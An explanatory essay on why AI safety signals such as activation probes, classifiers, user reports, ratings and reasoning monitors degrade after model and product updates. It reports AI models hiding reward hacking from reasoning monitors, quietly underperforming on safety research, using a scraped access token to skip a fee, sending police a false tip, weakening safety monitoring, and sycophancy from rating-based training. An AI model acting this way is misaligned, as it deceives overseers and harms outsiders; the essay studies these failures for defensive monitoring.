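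Most of the failures came from comparisons in which a chat model replaced a base model, which is an unusual change to make under a working detector. In the first part of the study, where all but one of the updates were of this kind, false positives at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. The second part is closer to normal product updates, covering four new versions of chat models and five steps in the later training of a model. The false positive rate stayed between half and twice its old value in six of these nine comparisons. Among the four new versions, it barely changed in two, doubled in one and fell sharply in one. The two parts also used different data and input formats, so Shire and Kim do not attribute the difference to the kind of update alone. They cite another study that also found smaller shifts when a model had already been through post-training.

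Safety training may be particularly disruptive. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on general instructions and on two sets of safety data. On a logarithmic scale, the threshold missed its target by five to seven times as much after safety training as after general training. A flag count is therefore least reliable after the kind of update whose effect on safety an operator wants to measure. However, the result comes from a single training run on each dataset, and some test prompts had leaked into one of the safety sets.

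### Predicting and repairing failures

An operator with dozens of probes may want to know which to check first. Duan trained models to predict each change in AUC from facts available before the update was tested, such as the probe's layer, its original accuracy and how far apart it placed the two classes. For families of updates missing from the training data, the predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. An operator with time to recheck 30% of cells would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops by using the predictions.

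The predictions were less useful for an unfamiliar model, with a correlation of 0.67 compared with 0.64 for the averages. That gain was smaller than the margin Duan had set in advance. The study had only two models, so each test used predictions fitted to one model and applied to the other. The method can help set priorities but can't replace testing.

Duan also repaired probes without new labels. The repair runs the same prompts through the old and new models, finds a mathematical map that turns the new activations back into the old ones, and applies the map before the probe. A single map can serve every probe on the same layer. Of the 216 cells Duan tested, 111 had degraded enough to need a repair, and the repair worked on all 111.

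The standard for success was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. The results were much better than this required, with repaired probes for personal information reaching an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the gains did not come from fitting alone.

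The repair needs activations from both versions of the model. A company that runs its own model can easily save them before a release, but a customer who uses the model through an online service usually can't get them. The repair also restores the ranking of prompts, not the false positive rate. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map. One left the false positive rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests, and the other did so in 13 of 27.

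Resetting the threshold is simpler. The operator keeps about 1,000 harmless prompts, runs them through the new model and adjusts the threshold until the probe again flags 1% of them. In the first part of Shire and Kim's study, this brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target. It doesn't necessarily restore sensitivity. For the base Mistral model, sensitivity was 40% before the update and 35% after the reset. The stored prompts also have to resemble current traffic. A reset can't fix a probe whose direction is badly wrong, so the operator may need a new map as well.

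To try to avoid the problem, Bakker and Louizos describe each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred fixed reference prompts. If an update rotates all the activations together, these angles stay the same. Probes built on the angles held up better than ordinary probes after quantization and fine-tuning, and many also worked on separately trained models.

The probes were not equally reliable on every model, however. On one set of safety data, they had an average AUC of 0.95 on their own model and 0.86 on other models in the same group. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model outside that group, the average was only 0.58, though this estimate is uncertain because very few of that model's replies were unsafe. Probes therefore still need to be tested after they are moved to another model, even if moving them is easy.

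### Does a tiny drift break every classifier?

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that companies must retrain their safety classifiers with every model update. They trained classifiers to detect toxic comments from embeddings, which here are activations that represent a whole text, scaled to a length of 1. They distorted the embeddings to imitate a model update. The AUC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, while the classifiers' average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. In 72% of the errors, confidence was above 80%. They put the breaking point at a drift of 2%, or about one degree.

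The experiment did not update any model, and the simulated drift was much larger than one degree. According to the equations, a drift of 0.02 means adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each coordinate of the embedding. The smaller model has 896 coordinates, so the total length of the noise is about

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

In so many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding, which has a length of 1. The angle between the old and new embeddings is therefore about arctan 0.60, or 31 degrees. An angle of one degree would require noise about thirty times smaller. At a drift of 0.028, where the AUC reached 0.50, the angle is about 40 degrees.

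The noise is also large compared with the differences between comments. Because every embedding has length 1, the typical spread of a coordinate can't exceed 1/√896, or about 0.033. Noise of 0.02 is therefore at least 60% of the spread, and more if the embeddings resemble each other, so it is not surprising that a classifier would struggle.

Still, the paper's theory doesn't predict a collapse. At a drift of 0.02, it gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79, which the paper treats as roughly the point where classification fails. But the ratio compares squared quantities, so a typical score is √2.79, or 1.67, times the standard deviation of the noise. The noise would push such a score across the boundary only about 5% of the time. Either most scores were much closer to the boundary or the classifier's weights were much larger than the calculation assumes.

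The result for "directional" drift is harder to accept. In this test, Sahoo and colleagues added the same fixed vector to every embedding. For a linear classifier, that adds the same amount to every score, so neither the order of the comments nor the AUC changes. Rescaling the embeddings to a length of 1 afterwards changes the order only slightly. Yet the paper reports that the AUC fell to around 0.5 under every kind of drift, which may mean that the code did something different from the equations.

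Evidence from real updates suggests the opposite. Tsatsos found that the AUC barely changed between real models, even though every rotation measured was larger than the main simulations' maximum of 13.5 degrees. The two angles are not quite the same, since one describes whole embeddings and the other the direction between two classes, but the contrast is still striking. A real update also affects similar texts in similar ways, which is why Duan could reverse its effects with a single map. Such a map can't reverse noise that varies randomly between comments, and even retraining would recover only part of the loss.

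Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their method may not reflect real updates, and list the size of drift in production as unknown. They also claim that training a model to follow instructions makes toxic text harder to detect. But they compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with an instruction-tuned one of 4 billion, so the difference in model size could explain the result.

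The warning about confidence holds even if the simulation is flawed. A linear classifier's confidence depends only on how far a score lies from the boundary. If an update moves harmless prompts far into the region the classifier treats as harmful, the classifier will flag them with high confidence. An operator therefore can't use average confidence to show that a detector still works.

### Detectors in production

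Google's and Anthropic's papers on production detectors cover how the detectors handle new prompts in much more detail than how they handle new models. Kramár and colleagues tested probes for cyberattack requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using prompts only. Two standard designs, trained on short prompts, missed 10% and 14% of short attacks, but 88% and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts, such as those containing several code repositories. A product update that lets users send longer prompts could therefore disable a probe without changing the model's weights.

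A new probe design missed 3% of the long attacks but 26% of attacks spread over several turns. Training an older design on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The best combination used the probe for clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% or so to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google says these findings informed the probes it now runs in Gemini. The main experiments varied the prompts but not the model, so they don't show whether a probe would still work on a new version of Gemini.

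Anthropic's system for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also has two stages. In the version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe on that model's activations screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. On real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%.

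Flag rates are a poor guide to misuse because they depend so much on the detector. The first published version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic. The four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compare had rates of 0.073%, 0.038%, 0.036% and 0.050%. The last was the hardest to defeat, yet it flagged about 40% more traffic than the third. Its rate was 87% lower than that of the first published version, but this does not show that dangerous requests fell by the same amount.

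Two-stage systems can also hide a failing probe. If an update makes the probe flag too much, the second stage will reject many of the extra false alarms, and the main visible effect may be higher computing costs. If the update makes it flag too little, harmful exchanges never reach the second stage, and no record shows that they are missing. Even for the exchanges it receives, the second stage doesn't fully correct the probe's errors, since Anthropic's final score gives the probe a weight of 55%.

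Anthropic adjusts its detectors as it develops them. It set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It also used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 in its experiments and one on Sonnet 4.5 in production, which suggests that it fits a new probe to each model it guards. For classifiers that take text as input, it was less concerned about which model they guarded. It compared a system protecting Claude Sonnet 3.7 with one protecting Claude Opus 4, and Cunningham and colleagues judged that the difference in guarded models mattered little, which is reasonable for a text classifier but would not be for a probe.

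Neither paper's main results compare a detector's sensitivity and false positive rate before and after an update to the model it monitors. Google and Anthropic may well make that comparison privately. Fitting a new probe for each model would avoid many of the failures Duan found, but each new probe has its own error rates, so flag counts from two releases can't be compared without a labelled audit of both.

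Anthropic has since moved towards tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026, reports that these tools now underlie some of Anthropic's production monitors but are not reliable enough to be its main defence.

Rechecking a detector on old test cases would also miss a harm that first appears in the new model. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its monitors mostly failed to detect GPT-6 Astra quietly doing worse work on safety research. This behaviour was essentially absent from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

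## User reports and ratings after an interface change

Users report problems to the company through a menu, a button and a form, so redesigning any of these can affect the reports. New model weights can't disable user reports the way they can disable an activation probe, because a person detects the problem.

### From a bad experience to a counted report

A complaint has to pass six steps before it appears on a dashboard. Someone meets the harm, recognises it, objects to it, finds the reporting control and finishes the form. Then triage, the sorting of incoming reports by type and urgency, has to put the complaint in the right category. If each probability applies only to the cases that survived the step before, then:

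counted reports = harmful cases × P(meets) × P(recognises) × P(objects) × P(finds) × P(finishes) × P(triaged correctly)

A hypothetical chatbot has 100,000 harmful conversations a month. An update adds one screen to its report form, asking users to pick the rule that the chatbot broke. Half the people who used to finish the form now give up.

| Step | Probability before | Cases left before | Probability after | Cases left after |
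|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the harm | 0.80 | 80,000 | 0.80 | 80,000 |
| Recognises it | 0.50 | 40,000 | 0.50 | 40,000 |
| Objects to it | 0.50 | 20,000 | 0.50 | 20,000 |
| Finds the control | 0.20 | 4,000 | 0.20 | 4,000 |
| Finishes the form | 0.60 | 2,400 | 0.30 | 1,200 |
| Triage sorts it correctly | 0.75 | 1,800 | 0.75 | 900 |

The number of counted reports halves after the update, although the amount of harm stays the same. Even before the update, the count included fewer than 2% of harmful conversations, so it was never a usable estimate of prevalence. At best it could show a trend, and it can't do that across the change to the new screen.

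Other updates affect other steps in the reporting process. Moving the report button into a submenu makes it harder to find. A model that writes more convincing falsehoods makes users less likely to recognise them, and an agent that works unattended makes it less likely that anyone sees the harm at all. Feedback can also be lost after the user submits it, as happened when Skype's new rating screen failed to send poor ratings.

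A company can trace part of the loss by logging how many people open the form. In the example, the number of people with a genuine complaint who open it is 4,000 both before and after the update, so the loss must happen in the form. But people who never open the form leave no record in this log, so the company can't see how many are lost in the first three steps.

The extra screen may still be a good idea. Suppose the old form also brought in 7,600 mistaken complaints, so that only 24% of the 10,000 completed reports were genuine. If the new screen deters 80% of the mistaken complaints and half of the genuine ones, reviewers receive 2,720 reports, of which 44% are genuine, and they can answer the genuine ones sooner. A company can therefore have a good reason to make a change even if it makes the report count useless for tracking trends.

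Ratings have a similar weakness, because a redesign can change who gives them. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 replies are good. If users rate 1% of the good replies and 5% of the bad ones, the company receives 90 positive ratings and 50 negative ones, or 64% positive. If an update then makes the app prompt users for ratings more insistently, and they rate 10% of both kinds, the company receives 900 positive ratings and 100 negative ones. The score rises to 90% even though the replies are no better.

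### Facebook's reporting hurdles and Instagram's surveys

Facebook provides a real example of added friction. *Facebook Says AI Will Clean Up the Platform. Its Own Engineers Have Doubts* (Seetharaman, Horwitz and Scheck, 2021), which draws on internal documents obtained by *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that in 2019 Facebook cut the time its reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. These changes made the company depend more on automated detection and made that detection look more successful.

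Second, a drop in user reports could raise Facebook's "proactive rate", the share of removed hate speech that its own systems had found before any user reported it. If AI finds 800 posts and user reports lead to the removal of another 200, the rate is 80%. If reports then halve, and the removals they lead to fall to 100, the rate rises to 89%, although the AI finds as many posts as before.

A drop in user reports can explain only a small part of Facebook's published improvement. The proactive rate rose from 23.6% in late 2017 to more than 97% in 2021. If fewer reports were the only cause, removals prompted by users would have had to fall by a factor of about 100 while automated removals stayed constant. Facebook's detectors must have been removing far more than before.

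Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice-president of integrity, replied in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that removals were the wrong thing to look at. He pointed instead to prevalence, which had fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters, to about five views of hate speech in every 10,000 views of content. Hiding the report button doesn't affect prevalence, because Facebook estimates it by having reviewers label a sample of what people see. But this labelled audit counts only what Facebook's policy forbids.

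Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook who returned to advise Instagram from 2019 to 2021, thought this left out most of what was upsetting teenagers. He pressed the company to ask users directly about their bad experiences. In one Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Horwitz (2023) reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that users were about 100 times more likely to say they had witnessed bullying than Meta's prevalence figures implied. Meta's spokesman answered that prevalence figures and surveys of users' perceptions measure different things, and that the company acts on both.

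Meta is right that the two measures differ, and some of the gap may arise because one counts views and the other counts people. A person who sees 1,000 posts in a week, each with a 0.05% chance of containing hate speech, has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one such post. A tiny share of views can therefore affect a large share of people. But Meta's reply doesn't refute Béjar's main point, because an unwanted advance can do harm without breaking a written rule.

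A survey of randomly chosen users also doesn't rely on the report button or the form, so its results would stay comparable after a redesign of either. The results still depend on whether people recognise the harm and are willing to mention it, and on who agrees to answer.

### Three infrastructure faults at Anthropic

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of what caused waves of complaints about its products. Most of the complaints were about quality rather than safety, but they went through the same reporting chain as safety complaints.

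Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes faults from August and early September 2025. The first began on August 5, when Anthropic's routing software started sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later.

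The other two faults appeared in late August. A wrong setting on Google's TPU chips occasionally made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or make syntax errors in code. New code for choosing the next word also exposed an old fault in a compiler (the software that translates code into instructions for the chip), which sometimes dropped the most probable word from the options. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden that fault until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed.

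Some users could accurately report a bad week while others using the same model had no problems, because once the routing software had sent a request to the wrong server, it tended to send follow-up messages there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, and affected less than 0.0004% on Google's.

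Negative reports jumped on August 29, the day of the traffic change. Anthropic did not connect the two because it had no clear way to match complaints with recent infrastructure changes. It deployed the first fixes on September 2 and corrected the routing fault on September 4, 30 days after it began. The last rollouts continued until September 18. On September 9, Anthropic listed two resolved faults in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate them. The post-mortem eight days later listed three faults.

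A small calculation shows why complaints barely rose in the first weeks. Suppose users complain about 0.1% of normal replies and 2% of misrouted ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall complaint rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.115%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. With 16% misrouted, it reaches 0.40%, four times the normal level. These complaint rates are invented, but complaints will generally reveal a widespread fault much sooner than a narrow one, even if the narrow one badly affects the users who encounter it.

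Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which a test that scores only the final answer can miss. Anthropic's internal privacy rules were another obstacle because they limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. A user report may therefore give engineers an example they can examine, as well as adding to the count. If a redesign halves the number of reports, engineers also lose half of those examples.

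Afterwards, Anthropic built evaluations that better distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones. It also began running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, and set out to improve its tools for investigating feedback.

### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic explained another series of complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes them to three unrelated product changes: the lower default for reasoning effort, the caching fault and the instruction to write less. The new tests of the serving systems helped little because the faults this time were in Claude Code and related products. The API that outside developers use to access the models was unaffected.

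User feedback prompted the first of these changes. In February, some people using Opus 4.6 at high effort complained that it thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. Anthropic tested medium effort, found it slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and made it the default. It switched back because other users complained. Under each default, the people it served badly complained, while satisfied users had little reason to write, so Anthropic could not have learned which setting suited more people by counting complaints under one of them. It would have needed to compare both settings over the same weeks or ask a random sample of users.

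The caching fault was much harder to find. When a user resumed a session after more than an hour away, Claude Code was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it did so on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier actions. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

Others reported reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes this had the same cause, because the repeated deletions meant that text already processed could not be reused. A triage system that sorts complaints by topic could easily send the first group's complaints to engineers and the second group's to billing, and neither team would see how large the problem was.

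The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the fault hard to reproduce. One changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version meant for the public. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

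The instruction to write less had a similar history. It limited Claude to at most 25 words between actions, and at most 100 words in a final reply unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic found the 3% drop only after the complaints led it to remove lines from the instructions one by one and run a broader set of tests.

Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the problems because users sent feedback through the product or posted specific examples online. It also promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version, to test every change to Claude Code's instructions on each model, and to gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence. Gradual release should also make complaints easier to interpret. If 10% of users have a new version and send 30% of the complaints, the new version is a likely cause, provided that those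 users were no more likely than others to complain before they got it.

In future, models may catch some faults of this kind before they reach users. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the surrounding repositories, the model found the caching bug, which Opus 4.6 had missed.

The complaints were already in the news by the time Anthropic published its explanation on April 23. According to Fortune (2026), some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering, and users said they felt "gaslit" by the company's responses. Publicity like this can distort user reports. A user who has read that Claude Code is getting worse may report an ordinary mistake as a sign of the decline, much as alarming news about flu led healthy people to search for symptoms. Customers who no longer trust the company may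 also keep complaining after the fault is fixed.

Even so, both episodes are strong reasons to keep collecting user reports. Nobody at Anthropic had thought to write a test for a model that becomes forgetful after an hour's break, and a detector would have needed a definition of the fault first. Users could describe the problem without knowing its cause, and their reports didn't depend on the model's activations or the style of its replies.

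User reports were much weaker as a measurement. They showed that something was wrong, but not how many people it affected or which change was responsible. In both cases, Anthropic worked that out from its own systems. People's standards also change, so complaints can rise while the product improves. For example, a programmer who was delighted in 2024 by code that ran at all may now complain about code that runs slowly.

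### Harms that nobody reports

Claude Code's users complained because the faults got in the way of their own work. Users have less reason to complain about a harm they enjoy, such as flattery. Early testers seemed to like an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for being too sycophantic. Users have even less reason to complain when an agent gets them what they want at someone else's expense.

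Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes a case from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026). An Anthropic researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project when the model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the required fee. A user who only wanted the statistics would have thought the task went well and could have given the session an excellent rating.

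No user was involved in the false tip to the Philadelphia police. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved homicide and contained a police tip form. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reproduces what the model submitted, including a claim to have seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to send forms.

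The tip went unnoticed for 72 days until Anthropic discovered it on September 28. By the police's account, Anthropic told them on October 7. The police looked for the tip only after that and found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that it had never reached the centre that vets such information. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

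The reporting chain failed at its first step and would probably have failed at the next. Marking the tip as spam protected the investigation but kept the only people who could have objected from reading it. If a detective had read it, it would have looked like a tip from a vague human witness. The model had included a request for the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty, so they could not have traced it that way. A better feedback button in Claude would have made no difference, because the people affected were not using Claude.

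One false tip during a test does not show how often agents do this in products that customers use, and Anthropic judged that the cases it disclosed had "minimal real-world impact". But the delay cannot be put down to one badly designed test, because an agent's effects on outsiders often leave no trace that they would connect with an AI company. As companies give agents longer tasks and ask users to approve fewer steps, a larger share of any harm will occur where no user is watching. Complaints per task could then decline for years without the agents becoming any safer.

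Operators have to look for these actions in their own records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a two-stage search for models that had reached the open internet during cybersecurity exercises. Reading that many transcripts at one a minute would take a person about 915 years, so the first pass has to be automated. Such a search has its own sensitivity and false positive rate. It also finds only the kinds of behaviour that somebody has thought to look for, and user reports are strongest at revealing the other kinds.

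After finding the false tip, Anthropic shut down the test behind it and added a validation step for future tests. It also built tools that blocked all the disclosed cases in trials, and it cut off live internet access for every internal evaluation until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A company can cut off access in its own tests, but many customers use agents because they can act on the live internet.

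## Signals altered by training or by the model itself

Skype's rating bug and MSN's bot filter distorted data by accident, and such accidents can push a signal in either direction. But a developer can also train a model on what a signal records, by rewarding answers that users rate highly or penalising behaviour that a monitor flags. Training then pushes the reading towards "better", whether or not the behaviour improves. If only the reading improves, the result is a directional break, a case of Goodhart's law in which the pressure comes from training.

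In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a coding model earns one point for passing a test. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, while a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task always passes. A monitor reads the model's written reasoning and subtracts a point whenever it flags a shortcut.

| Behaviour | Average points for the task | Chance of a flag | Average total |
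|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, discussed in the reasoning | 1.0 | 80% | 0.2 |
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0% | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 10% | 0.9 |

With the penalty, an honest attempt scores better than an open shortcut, as the developer intended, but a silent shortcut scores best. The penalty rewards any fall in the flag-rate term π × s, so a fall in sensitivity (s) counts as much as a fall in prevalence (π). The model loses points when it lowers prevalence, because honest attempts often fail, but it loses none when it lowers sensitivity.

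Penalties don't always ruin a signal. If the monitor still caught more than 40% of the silent shortcuts, honest attempts would earn more reward than taking them. Training also can't reinforce a silent shortcut that the model never tries.

Random drift is easier to manage than errors that all go in one direction, which accumulate. Drift raises some readings and lowers others, so the errors partly cancel over several releases, and someone investigates when flags suddenly jump. If each of five updates instead cut a detector's sensitivity by a tenth while the harm stayed the same, correct flags would fall by 41% in total. The team working to reduce the harm would see what looked like steady progress and have little reason to question it.

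### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

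In its second account, OpenAI said the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment, and neither account separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

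Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model without live users, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the few users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the ratings were part of both the training reward and the evidence for release. Training a model to get good ratings should raise its ratings, so they were weak evidence that the answers had improved. Random assignment could not solve this problem, because even if the test measured users' immediate reactions accurately, those reactions were still weak evidence of better answers.

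Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh those impressions against good metrics. It relied on the metrics and later called this the wrong decision.

Two days after the full release, OpenAI could see from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. User feedback therefore helped expose a fault that it had probably helped cause. OpenAI thanked everyone who had "spoken up", which suggests that people's descriptions of the problem mattered. A written complaint can explain that an answer is dangerously agreeable, but a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user just enjoyed the flattery.

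OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and personality, even if A/B tests look good and the evidence consists of proxy measurements or testers' impressions. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try models early and announce even subtle updates. It did not promise to stop training on users' ratings, though its first account said it would revise how it used feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is a better target because users may tire of flattery, but once a model has been trained on it, a rise in measured satisfaction is no longer independent evidence either.

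Outside scrutiny grew after a *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". The article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which says sycophantic models tailor answers to exploit evaluators' quirks instead of improving the answers.

In April 2025, OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process, but by October the company had automated tests for it. That month's GPT-5 update showed a much larger improvement on those tests than in clinicians' judgements. The gap may have arisen because training fitted the tests too closely, or because the two comparisons differed in other ways.

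### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out a chain of thought, the text in which they work through a problem before answering. Developers monitor it because a model that is about to cheat often writes that it will. In October 2026, Google disclosed that a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally been applied to this text during training.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that features associated with reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the intended task) became 26% more common in the model's solutions over the training run. Over the same period, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, and the share of hacks it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

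The table applies these percentages to 1,000 initial shortcuts, assuming that the number of shortcuts rose in line with the 26%.

| Quantity | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 | +26% |
| Admitted in the reasoning | 888 | 801 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 | +310% |
| Hacking-related words (start = 100) | 100 | 39 | −61% |

A monitor that counted only admitted shortcuts would have reported a fall of about 10%, even though the true number had risen by a quarter. Dividing by the monitor's original sensitivity of 88.8% would not have corrected this, because sensitivity had dropped to 63.6%. If the number of shortcuts had stayed level, the monitor would have reported a fall of 28%.

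Someone who tracked the vocabulary would have been misled much more, and might have reported that the penalty had removed three fifths of the problem. Admitted shortcuts can't have fallen by the same 61% as the vocabulary, because then about 73% of the final shortcuts would have gone unadmitted, twice the share that Google found. Perhaps the model admitted shortcuts in fewer words, or wrote less about shortcuts it considered but didn't take.

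Google had better evidence than timing for blaming the penalty. In a comparable run, done after Google had removed the visibility of the model's thoughts, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is still a comparison of only two small runs. The penalised run was not part of any production model, so neither the 26% rise nor the silence about hacking should be attributed to Gemini 4 Argon. The quoted comparison also concerns what the model wrote, so it doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking.

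*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The policy is sensible, but the penalty in this case was accidental, so a developer also has to check what each part of its scoring software has access to.

### How well can models hide what they are thinking?

OpenAI research from March 2025, summarised in *The Most Forbidden Technique* by the blogger thezvi, found that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more accurate than monitoring its actions alone. But when the researchers penalised the reasoning directly, agents learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and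 asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

How quickly a penalty stops a model from mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning depends partly on how well the model can control what it writes there. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that this control was low across leading models, which is reassuring. A model that can't keep a shortcut out of its reasoning never gets the 0.9 in the table above.

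OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models, can increase models' control over their written reasoning. Better base models and some changes in architecture also let models solve more problems without writing any reasoning. OpenAI describes its measures of both abilities as imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. An update can therefore weaken this signal even if training never penalised the reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, similarly reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute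 expected.

Developers may also notice these changes late. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had an unusually strong ability to control its reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring it did not exist yet.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A large drop in cheating is strong evidence of better behaviour if testers detect cheating by inspecting the finished work. If they rely on what models write about their plans, they also need to show that the models haven't just become less likely to write down plans to cheat.

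A model can also interfere with a signal more directly. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its safety monitoring after treating routine instructions as permission. Flags may then disappear because the system records a smaller share of conversations, and improving the classifier can't recover the missing ones.

### Should developers train on feedback at all?

OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so keeping all feedback out of product development would leave many faults unfixed.

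However, a company can use feedback without turning it into a reward. When Claude Code became forgetful in 2026, complaints led Anthropic's engineers to a caching fault, which they fixed rather than changing the model in whatever way would reduce complaints. Reinforcement learning on ratings, by contrast, uses many responses to train the model toward whatever people rate highly, which can include flattery. Similarly, in Slingshot AI's simulations, choosing agreeable replies reduced signs of distress while users disclosed less.

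A developer that trains a model on user ratings needs a different kind of measurement to monitor it, such as clinicians' judgements of whole conversations. Training on half the users' ratings and saving the other half for monitoring guards against a model that has learned the habits of particular raters, but people in both halves enjoy flattery, so a more flattering model would raise both sets of ratings.

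Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose training models to write reasoning that is informative about their own output, rather than leaving the reasoning alone. They measure this by mutual information, which is high when knowing the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. The method needs no labels and no monitor, so it doesn't teach a model to evade one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that nobody had deliberately degraded.

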